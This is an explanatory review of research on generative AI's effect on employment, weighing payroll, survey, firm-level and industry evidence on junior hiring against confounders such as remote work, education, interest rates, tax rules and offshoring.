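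The reply on interest rates is only partly convincing. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that produce goods. They may be of little use for technology firms, which had borrowed and hired heavily when interest rates were low. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. But a slump confined to the technology industry can't fully explain the gap, which remains after the researchers exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

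In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared young workers in different occupations within the same firm and found that the employment decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. They accepted that earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes. A start in 2024 fits the spread of AI much better, as SIEPR also notes. These within-firm estimates became less stable when the researchers improved their data for the August revision. They still point towards a decline, but their precision varies with the sample.

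In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the objection about timing without tying it to interest rates. As part of their evidence, they compare the first jobs of 2021 and 2022 graduates with those of the classes of 2013 to 2020.

The longer ADP sample confirms that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in office jobs than in restaurants and shops. By mid-2020 the most exposed quintile had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, relative to 2018–2019. It has since lost about 30 points. This decline had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and has since left the most exposed quintile about 17 points below its 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed.

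If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022. It has continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates stopped rising and then fell. The pandemic boom and interest rates are therefore less plausible explanations for the recent part of the decline, though other lasting changes that happened at about the same time could still explain it.

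### Remote work

Remote work is one such change. New recruits are harder to train remotely, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that, in their data, early-career workers' share of new hires has fallen roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

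Occupations suited to AI also tend to be suited to remote work. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Software developers are near the top of both, and electricians are near the bottom. In a study that measures only AI exposure, an effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

Lambert and Schindler first looked at exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, and each seemed to predict a fall in junior hiring. The difference in exposure between construction carpenters and financial analysts, for example, corresponded to about one in twenty hires shifting from a junior to a senior worker by 2025. When they analysed both exposures together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions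 that had offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors, which is stronger evidence than an exposure score.

The Stanford researchers got a different result using ADP's records. Allowing for remote work reduced the estimated decline only slightly, from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. They also found the gap in occupations that people can't do from home. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists have fairly high AI exposure but have to be on site, so remote work is unlikely to explain what has happened to them. When the researchers copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

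Differences in the data may explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and judged whether a worker was junior from the position and work history. The ADP researchers used payroll records, which show more reliably who has a job, but they had to use age to measure seniority. The samples also differ, since the ADP data cover only the company's clients in one country. Until someone applies both definitions of "junior" to the same workers, there is no strong reason to prefer one result. Lambert and Schindler say their findings don't rule out a strong effect of AI, because the study covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

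Both explanations may also be right. Harvard economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work split junior jobs into separate, documented tasks that software could then take over. The Stanford team cites research showing that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. If both explanations are right, there would be no clear way to divide the decline between them.

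### Education

The objection that most weakens the ADP result concerns education. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates than less exposed ones, and the pandemic disrupted part of recent graduates' education. Employers might have become less keen to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI.

The table gives the estimated change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. The estimates use the sample that begins in 2018, and the ranges are approximate 95% intervals based on the standard errors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published.

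| What the estimate allows for | Change (percentage points) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the sample that begins in 2021, controlling for education reduces the estimate by more, from 19.3 to 5.9 points. But the last range in the table includes both zero and the original estimate of 17.9, so the data are compatible with either no effect or the full effect.

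The range is so wide partly because there are few suitable comparisons. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so researchers can't compare highly exposed graduate jobs with graduate jobs that have almost no exposure. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which worse university education can't easily explain. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference, so it is hard to attribute the decline to AI.

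Brynjolfsson and colleagues also question whether to control for education at all. If AI replaces what people learn at university, then a decline in graduate jobs is the effect they want to measure, and controlling for education hides it. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range, roughly 9 to 18 points in the 2018 sample. That is reasonable as long as readers don't treat the larger number as established.

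### Is the pattern national?

The sample of ADP clients over-represents large firms and manufacturers, under-represents shops and restaurants, and includes hardly any businesses with fewer than ten employees. If a young programmer joins a start-up instead of a large company, the sample has one fewer worker even though total employment hasn't changed.

The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2.2% relative to the least exposed fifth, with a range from a 5.5% shortfall to a 1.1% gain. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13.2%.

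The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21% in the survey and 23% in ADP's data. In education, health care and public administration, exposed occupations grew 25% faster than unexposed ones in the survey but lagged them by 7% in ADP's data.

Some of the difference may come from a change in the survey. In 2024 the Census Bureau revised how it estimates immigration, which changed the weight given to each respondent, and it advised against comparing totals between years. Counting respondents without weights raises the gap in the survey from 2.2% to 4.7%, still far below ADP's figure. The gap therefore can't be assumed to be as large nationally as in ADP's data, though there is good reason to believe ADP's figure for the office industries where AI use is most common.

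*AI and Young-adult Jobs*, by Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, identifies a different problem with national data. Unemployment has risen more among young graduates than among young people without degrees, partly because many of those without degrees stopped looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed. The share of 22-to-25-year-olds with a job has fallen in both groups, and slightly more among those without degrees. Leaving out students makes little difference. Ozimek and Goldschlag doubt that AI can explain this, because the exposed jobs that young people without degrees often do make up too small a share of employment. Customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed people in this age group, and data entry clerks 0.2%.

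A reader of the article objected that graduates who can't find professional work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees. This ripple effect, which also appears in the task model, would make comparisons between exposed and unexposed workers less reliable, because AI would affect the unexposed workers too. Both groups are struggling, but either this effect or a general hiring slowdown could explain that.

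*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, also from the St. Louis Fed, gives AI a larger role than the bank's article that stressed the business cycle. It attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's district, centred on Missouri and Arkansas, to AI-related demand. The share of young people there with a job rose over the same period because more of them joined the labour force.

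### Evidence from other data

Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau looked for the same pattern in government employment records, which are far more representative than one company's clients but give workers' ages and industries, not their occupations. Tucker found less early-career hiring in industries with high AI exposure and, like the Stanford team, only a limited role for interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this supports the direction of their result. But some differences between exposed and unexposed industries in Tucker's data began before ChatGPT, so the data don't resolve the dispute about timing.

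Leland Crane and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve found that employment of programmers and others whose jobs involve a lot of coding is still growing, but more slowly than before, SIEPR reports. Online postings for software developers rose faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Both findings are consistent with the ADP study, in which employment of experienced developers also grew. They make it unlikely that AI has so far reduced the total demand for programmers.

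In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms with many jobs exposed to AI had reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. This makes a purely American cause less likely, but the study has the same weakness as the ADP study. These firms also have many jobs that people can do from home, and Lambert and Schindler list the study among those whose results may reflect remote work rather than AI. Danish research that links AI use at individual workplaces to employment records has found almost no effect. The next section covers studies of that kind.

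*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), the newest test, uses the official household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 with unemployment among graduates of the same age in the previous four summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu expected any effect to be easiest to detect that summer because AI had by then become common at work and most graduates look for their first job between June and August.

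Unemployment did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that graduates' unemployment was related to remote work.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026, but it is less informative about a gradual decline, because the comparison years of 2022 to 2025 include much of the period when the ADP gap was opening. Unemployment among recent graduates had reached 5.6% by early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. The unemployment rate also doesn't measure which occupations young people enter, which is mostly what the ADP study is about.

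In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" and say that no single study should be treated as definitive. Their planned monthly updates will show whether the gap keeps growing, but won't separate AI exposure from education and remote work, which overlap with it.

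## Do firms that adopt AI employ fewer people?

Studies of individual firms can distinguish companies that use AI from those that don't, which exposure scores can't do because they vary by occupation and not by employer. If two insurers employ the same mix of clerks and programmers but only one has adopted AI, a later gap in employment between them is less likely to come from differences in education or remote work.

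### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of insurers averaged 100 employees before adopting AI and 104 two years later, while similar insurers without AI went from 100 to 106. The adopters grew by two percentage points less than the others, so the estimated effect of AI is about 2% lower employment.

The method assumes that the two groups would have grown equally fast without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups grew equally fast before any firm adopted AI. If the adopters had already been growing three percentage points more than the others every two years, the same figures would imply a loss of about 5%.

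### Denmark: no measurable effect

The most detailed records of who uses AI come from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers matched the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay, hours and occupation.

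The researchers compared workplaces where the employer encouraged staff to use chatbots with workplaces where it didn't. Up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, total hours worked showed the same trend in both groups. The estimates rule out a gain or loss of more than 2%. Hiring and departures didn't differ either, even where the employer had also bought a company chatbot and trained staff to use it.

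Early-career employment has fallen in several AI-exposed Danish occupations, as it has in ADP's American payroll data, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Encouragement could have lowered the early-career share of employment there by at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbot use, so the largest possible effect across all workplaces is 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8%, so employers' adoption of chatbots can explain no more than about a quarter of the decline.

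The risk of bias from growing firms adopting AI first is less of a worry in this study than in most. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encourage chatbot use. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers without AI, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT was released, so a simpler comparison of pay would be misleading.

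Workers seem to spend the time that chatbots save them on other work. Among users, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. This resembles the reinstatement effect, though workers with new tasks have had no measurable rise in pay.

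The study's main weakness is that encouraging workers to use chatbots is a mild form of adoption. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had tried one, and even where employers provided encouragement, software and training, only 28% used one daily. The survey also sampled people who held an exposed job in June 2024, so it would have missed workplaces that had already eliminated those jobs. The records end before firms could buy the much more capable tools of 2025 and 2026.

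### Fewer junior staff at large American firms

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) did find a fall in junior employment at American firms. The study used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from the data company Revelio Labs, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. Only 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025, but they were mostly large and accounted for about 16% of employment in the data.

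Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at the adopters relative to the other firms. Senior employment grew faster at the adopters throughout. The adopters' junior staff shrank because they hired fewer juniors, as in the ADP study, even though fewer juniors left than before.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as losing a big customer. The relative decline in junior employment was again about 9%. It was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, and adopters' junior job advertisements became less likely to include tasks that AI can do. Both patterns would be expected if AI were replacing junior work.

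The fall began in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, which makes it harder to attribute to AI. The ADP study has the same problem. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore ran a second test, which tracks junior employment from the date each firm first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence than the first comparison, because a shock that hit every firm in early 2023 would be less likely to produce this pattern.

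The researchers suspect that firms cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do, though the study's data can't test this. If firms expected too much, the hiring may come back. Interest rates are a less likely cause, since unexpected changes in monetary policy did not affect junior employment differently at adopters than at other firms. Remote work is harder to rule out, since it may hurt juniors more than seniors, and firms with more remote work also tend to adopt AI.

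### Faster growth at small firms that spend heavily

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used firms' spending on AI to measure adoption. They matched the payment records of 21,559 American customers of Ramp, where two of the three researchers work, to Revelio's workforce data. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They grouped adopters by AI spending per employee, classing roughly the top third as heavy spenders, and compared each group with firms that adopted later and spent at a similar level.

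| | Never adopted | Lighter spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median employment growth in the year before adoption (for those that never adopted, the year to December 2024) | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Effect on total employment over two years | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
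| Effect on entry-level employment over two years | – | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

The 10% gain applies only to the heavy spenders, which are very small firms, though it is sometimes repeated as a finding about AI adopters in general. Multiplying the number of firms by their average size gives about 44,000 workers at the heavy spenders and 768,000 at the lighter ones. The lighter spenders therefore employ about 95% of the adopters' workers. They had no detectable change in employment, with a margin of error from a loss of nearly 4% to a gain of nearly 3%.

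Like the firms that bought robots, the heavy spenders on AI may have been growing anyway, so AI may not have caused their growth. Venture capitalists had funded 34% of the adopters, compared with under 10% of the firms that never adopted. Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later removes lasting differences between firms that want AI and firms that don't, but it would still overstate AI's effect if firms tend to adopt just as they start expanding.

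The data show signs of this. Employment at the heavy spenders already differed significantly from the comparison group in three of the 11 pre-adoption months that the researchers checked, when chance alone would usually produce one or none. The estimated gain also reaches 57% after two years, which is hard to attribute to software that initially cost about $34 per employee a month. By industry, the gain is statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes many software companies. The study is decent evidence that heavy AI use doesn't force small technology firms to shrink, but weak evidence that a typical employer would grow by adopting AI.

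### Job advertisements and European firms

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, the Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) studied online job advertisements from about a million American firms between September 2023 and November 2025. Firms that asked for AI skills in a larger share of their advertisements later posted slightly more jobs. If AI caused the whole difference, it would have raised postings by only 0.04% to 0.13% in 2025. Industries with higher AI use didn't post fewer jobs.

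Liu and Webber don't think the link is causal. They counted only total postings, so a firm that advertised for ten AI engineers instead of ten junior analysts would show no change.

A European study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with the problem that growing firms adopt AI first. It uses the adoption rate among comparable American firms in place of each European firm's own decision to adopt. Using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, it found that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce firms' employment in the short run.

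The method uses the American rate because a Belgian manufacturer's good year doesn't affect how many American manufacturers use AI. The method fails if something else affects similar firms in both Europe and America, such as a worldwide boom in demand for their products.

### What executives and workers report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, run from November 2025 to January 2026, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's headcount over the previous three years, and about as many reported no effect on productivity. The average reported effect on employment was a loss of 0.14% in Britain and 0.09% in the United States, and a gain of 0.07% in Germany and 0.32% in Australia.

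The same executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expect the largest cut, 1.4%, up from the 0.8% they expected in early 2025. A smaller group of British firms that expected cuts said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

These averages are rough because executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, whether the executive expected 6% or 30%. The forecasts also leave out firms that don't exist yet, and any jobs that appear elsewhere when AI lowers prices or raises incomes.

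According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the survey, American employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years, while American executives predict a fall of 1.2%. The executives' answers deserve more weight because executives make the hiring decisions and have forecast employment a year ahead fairly accurately. But they built that record in ordinary business conditions, so it is limited evidence that they can predict the effects of a new technology.

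The Census Bureau has also asked American businesses whether AI has affected their headcount. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms said it had, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. These are counts of firms, not workers, so the numbers of jobs gained and lost may differ.

However, the Bureau's researchers found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that firms that used AI in more business functions, and made more operational investment in it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. Once the researchers allowed for those two factors, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link with job cuts. The firms that used AI most broadly also tended to perform better commercially, so the cuts probably don't just reflect struggling businesses.

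### Why the results differ

| Study | How it measured adoption | All staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | No change, to within 2% | No measurable change |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firm has advertised for an AI integrator | Senior staff kept growing | −9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, lighter spenders | Payments to AI companies | No detectable change | No detectable change |
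| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | Payments to AI companies | +10% | +12% |
| Liu and Webber | AI skills in earlier job advertisements | No fall in job advertisements | – |

Studies disagree most about junior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9% fall at large companies that recruit AI specialists, while Kharazian and colleagues found a 12% rise at firms with an average of 27 employees, many of them in technology. Both used Revelio's data. Among Ramp customers that spent less on AI, which are bigger firms, the entry-level share of staff fell by 0.5 percentage points and the share of managers rose by 0.7 points. Larger firms may therefore be shifting towards senior staff while small technology firms hire at every level.

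A shift of this kind can leave total employment unchanged. If a firm has 40 juniors and 60 seniors, a 9% fall in juniors and a 6% rise in seniors cancel out. An executive there could truthfully report no effect on headcount, and the firm's total job postings might not fall either. But such a shift can't explain the Danish result, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at early-career workers separately. The Danish and American results may differ because firms that recruit AI specialists use AI more deeply than firms that only encourage staff to use chatbots, or the American decline may have another cause.

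Measures based on job advertisements miss most firms that use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that almost 6% of firms had mentioned AI in a job posting by the end of 2025, far below the adoption rates in business surveys. Many firms that these studies classify as non-adopters must therefore be using it. If AI reduced employment by 4% and a third of the comparison group also used it, the estimated loss would be only 2.7%, because AI would have lowered employment in both groups. This error makes effects look smaller than they are, so it casts more doubt on findings of no effect than on the 9% fall.

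Growing firms tend to adopt AI first, which makes AI look better for employment than it is. This could explain much of the growth at the firms in Ramp's data that spend heavily on AI, but it can't easily explain why large adopters cut back on junior staff while adding senior staff.

Job losses at competitors are also a problem, as they were in the studies of robots. If an adopter takes customers from a firm in the comparison group, and that firm cuts jobs as a result, the adopter's employment growth looks even stronger by comparison.

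Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects are small in Denmark, partly because the 11 exposed occupations have kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings. That steady share is reassuring about Danish employment up to 2024, but it doesn't rule out that adopters and non-adopters alike stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve.

Job losses among freelancers don't appear in an adopter's headcount. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's payment records to study firms that had bought a lot of work through online freelance marketplaces. These firms later spent less on freelancers and adopted AI more intensively than other firms. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary, each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with about three cents more spent on AI. If the software did the same work at that price, this would be the opposite of "so-so" automation.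 But the firms may also have stopped needing some of the work or given it to their own staff.

### Which findings hold up

The evidence is fairly strong that AI had not caused large cuts in total employment at typical adopting firms by the end of 2025. The Danish records, the European study, the payment data on lighter spenders and the executives' answers all support this, and their weaknesses differ. A small loss is still possible. The exposed occupations make up 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. If the 43% of Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots had each lost 2% of their hours in those occupations, total hours worked nationally would have fallen by just under 0.2%.

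It is also reasonably well established that when AI leads firms to reduce staff, they do so mainly by hiring fewer people. Hosseini and Lichtinger's employment records, the British executives' plans and the ADP study all support this.

It is still unclear whether adopting AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The American evidence that it did is more direct than a comparison between occupations, but the Danish study tested the same idea and found no effect. Payroll records for large American firms, matched to each firm's spending on AI, would be a better test than job advertisements or employees' reports of their employer's policy.

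These results may not hold when firms use AI more extensively. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, and firms with broader use more often reported cutting jobs.

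## Why is it hard to attribute an industry's job losses to AI?

Most of the firm-level studies use data that end in 2025 or earlier, so claims about AI and jobs in 2026 rest heavily on monthly industry statistics. These statistics measure an industry's job losses well, but they don't record the causes. Software and information services are a useful test case because firms in these industries adopted AI early and have been losing jobs.

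### Software and information jobs since 2019

US statistics divide software work between two industries. The information sector includes software publishers, web hosting and search engines, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. Firms that write or manage software for clients mostly belong to the other industry, computer systems design.

| | Information sector | Computer systems design |
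|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 2.9 million | about 2.2 million |
| Highest level after the pandemic | about 3.1 million | 2.53 million |
| October 2025 | 2.85 million | 2.38 million |
| October 2026 | 2.73 million | 2.35 million |

The October figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The peak for computer systems design comes from GuruFocus' *All Employees* (2025), which reproduces an older version of the Bureau's data, so the size of the fall from that peak is approximate.

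The information sector lost 119,000 jobs, or 4%, in the year to October 2026, while total US employment grew by 0.6%. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs* (2026), an article on a finance blog, points out that the sector is back to its 2015 size. But telephone companies, film studios and broadcasters account for 59% of the year's loss. Telephone companies, which have been shrinking since the early 2000s, lost 35,000 jobs. Publishers, including software publishers, lost 23,500 jobs, and data-processing and web-hosting firms lost 25,900. Computer systems design lost another 25,600, about 1% of its workforce.

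The sector has also had sharp falls that are hard to blame on AI. It lost 56,000 jobs between April and August 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Information* (2024). Hollywood writers and actors were on strike that summer, and much film production had stopped.

Software employment can also fall for years after a boom, even without AI. Technology shares collapsed in March 2000, and employment in the information sector began to fall about a year later and kept falling for roughly a decade. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time equivalent employees* (2025), which counts part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones, employment in computer systems design fell by 14% between 2001 and 2003 and did not pass its 2001 level until 2007.

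### Five explanations for the same decline

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the later cuts corrected for that. The whole economy was hiring fast at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average job growth at 562,000 a month in 2021 and 392,000 in the first eleven months of 2022, compared with 48,000 in the year before October 2026.

Job cuts that correct pandemic over-hiring should end once firms are back to the size they would have reached without the boom. The information sector is already smaller than in 2019, so over-hiring is a poor explanation for its latest losses. Computer systems design is harder to judge because it is still about 7% larger than in 2019, and we don't know how much it would have grown without the pandemic. If it would have grown by 2% a year, to about 2.5 million jobs now, it has cut far more than the excess, but if it would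 not have grown at all, it still has too many workers.

A change in tax law could also have led firms to employ fewer developers. Until 2022, US companies could deduct research spending, including software developers' pay, from their taxable income in the year they spent it. From 2022, a provision of the 2017 tax law made them spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for research done abroad. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States. It made no profit, but under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It would owe 21% federal tax on the other $900,000, which is $189,000.

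Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. The lack of that deduction is a plausible cause of job cuts between 2022 and 2024, but if so, some jobs should have returned after it was restored. Computer systems design kept losing jobs, which counts against the tax explanation unless firms are slow to rehire.

Offshoring can shrink American payrolls as automation does, but it should also raise a company's foreign headcount or its payments to foreign contractors. AI could make offshoring easier, for example by helping contractors abroad write to American clients. The two causes would then be hard to separate even with good data.

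Companies may also have moved money from salaries to AI equipment. Lichtenberg reports Goldman figures showing that US investment in AI hardware was running $697 billion above its 2022 level in late 2026, an increase equal to 2.1% of gross domestic product. If companies are cutting jobs to pay for this equipment, the deepest cuts should be at those that build data centres, and recruiters and event planners should be losing jobs as well as programmers.

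If AI is replacing workers, firms should cut mainly jobs whose tasks software can take over, and only after they start using AI. Firms that only subscribe to AI tools should also be cutting jobs.

| Explanation | When losses should occur | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | From late 2022, ending when firms return to their earlier trend | Largest cuts at firms that grew most in 2021–2022 |
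| Research tax rule | 2022–2024, then some recovery | Largest cuts at firms with high research spending and little cash |
| Offshoring | Any time | More staff or contractors abroad doing the same work |
| Money moved to AI investment | When a firm's AI spending rises | Cuts in jobs that AI can't do |
| AI doing the work | After a firm adopts capable tools | Cuts in tasks that AI has taken over, with no fall in output |

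All five factors could have reduced technology employment in 2023 and 2024. So could higher interest rates and remote work, which complicate the studies of young workers. The causes are easier to tell apart in 2026, because the tax rule had gone by then and most over-hiring should have been corrected. The recent losses are therefore better evidence of an effect of AI than the larger losses before them, though offshoring and AI investment could also explain them.

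A single job loss can also have several causes. A company that over-hired in 2021 might decide to cut 100 people regardless of AI, then choose the 100 whose work AI can most easily do. AI would then affect which people lost their jobs, but not how many.

### Programmers and the industries they work in

Following an occupation across industries can rule out some explanations for job losses. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the official household survey to track occupations in which programming is an important skill. They asked whether programmers were losing ground because their industries were slowing or because employers wanted fewer programmers relative to other staff.

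To see how their method works, suppose 40% of programmers work in an industry that shrinks by 1%, and 60% work in industries that grow by 2%. If every industry kept the same proportion of programmers, programmer employment would grow by 0.8% (0.4 × −1% + 0.6 × 2%). If it actually falls by 2%, the difference of 2.8 percentage points must come from employers changing the mix of people they employ.

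The number of programmers has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before, after adjusting for changes in their industries. In the information sector, slower industry growth explains some of the slowdown, but a substantial part remains. Crane and Soto also found that about 40% of programmers work in computer systems design, which is outside the information sector, so analysts who use that sector to represent "tech" leave out the largest group of programmers.

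This result makes a general slump in technology a less convincing explanation, but causes other than AI could also have changed the mix of staff at about the same time. The tax rule applied to developers' pay but not to most salespeople's, and companies often send programming abroad while keeping management at home. Firms may also have over-hired programmers more than other staff during the pandemic.

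The method could also miss some of AI's effect. If customers used AI to write their own programs instead of buying them, software companies might employ fewer people in every occupation. Crane and Soto's calculation would attribute that decline to the industry, not to AI's effect on programmers. It also leaves out any jobs that AI creates by raising productivity elsewhere.

### How the choice of comparison changes the estimate

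Suppose two industries each employ 1,000 workers. Over two years of rapid AI adoption, the industry exposed to AI shrinks by 5%, to 950 workers, while the unexposed one grows by 1%, to 1,010. If both would have grown equally fast without AI, the exposed industry would also have had 1,010 workers, so the estimated effect is a loss of 60 jobs. That includes the 50 jobs that disappeared and ten that the industry never created.

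Now suppose the exposed industry's growth was already two percentage points below the other's in the two years before AI. If that gap had continued without AI, the exposed industry would have had 990 workers, and the estimated loss would fall to 40 jobs.

Suppose also that ten of the people who lost their jobs to AI took new jobs in the unexposed industry. Without AI, that industry would have stayed at 1,000 workers. The exposed industry, growing two percentage points less, would have had 980 rather than 950, so AI eliminated 30 of its jobs. Because ten of those 30 people found new jobs, the two industries together have only 20 fewer jobs than they would have had without AI.

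| What the estimate allows for | Exposed industry without AI | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the unexposed industry | 1,010 | −60 |
| Also the trend before AI | 990 | −40 |
| Also workers who moved | 980 | −30 |
| Both industries combined | – | −20 |

If the exposed industry had been growing faster than the comparison industry, removing the earlier trend makes the loss look larger, as with firms that were already growing before they adopted AI. A 2021–2022 baseline for software would therefore make almost any later period look disastrous.

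The adjustment for movers assumes that the unexposed industry created ten extra jobs. If the movers took jobs that other applicants would have filled, the industry's total would be the same as without AI, and those applicants would bear part of the loss. The comparison can also understate job losses. If retail is the comparison industry and people who lose office jobs spend less in shops, both industries shrink and the gap between them narrows.

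### Goldman Sachs's industry estimates

Goldman Sachs' estimate of net job losses from AI has changed considerably in a short time. In April, its *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) put them at about 16,000 a month over the previous year, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Curry (2026), in *AI Is Slashing 16,000 Jobs a Month in the US*, explains that AI eliminated 25,000 jobs a month where it replaces people and added 9,000 where it helps them do more.

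By June the estimate had fallen to about 11,000. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes almost all of the improvement to data-centre construction rather than to a slowdown in the replacement of office workers. If so, the 11,000 is net of the construction jobs added, and the drag on office employment is larger.

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August the bank's economists thought the damage from AI was limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October they thought it had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Telecommunications is a weak example because of its long decline. Finance has been losing jobs too, but mortgage lenders and brokers were already cutting staff after interest rates rose in 2022.

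Goldman's more general evidence is a correlation across industries. Lichtenberg reports that, outside manufacturing, industries with higher AI adoption have had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. He reports that the bank calls the relationship statistically significant, meaning that a pattern this strong would rarely arise by chance if adoption and job growth were unrelated. This is better evidence than a few examples of struggling industries, but it doesn't establish that adoption caused the weak growth.

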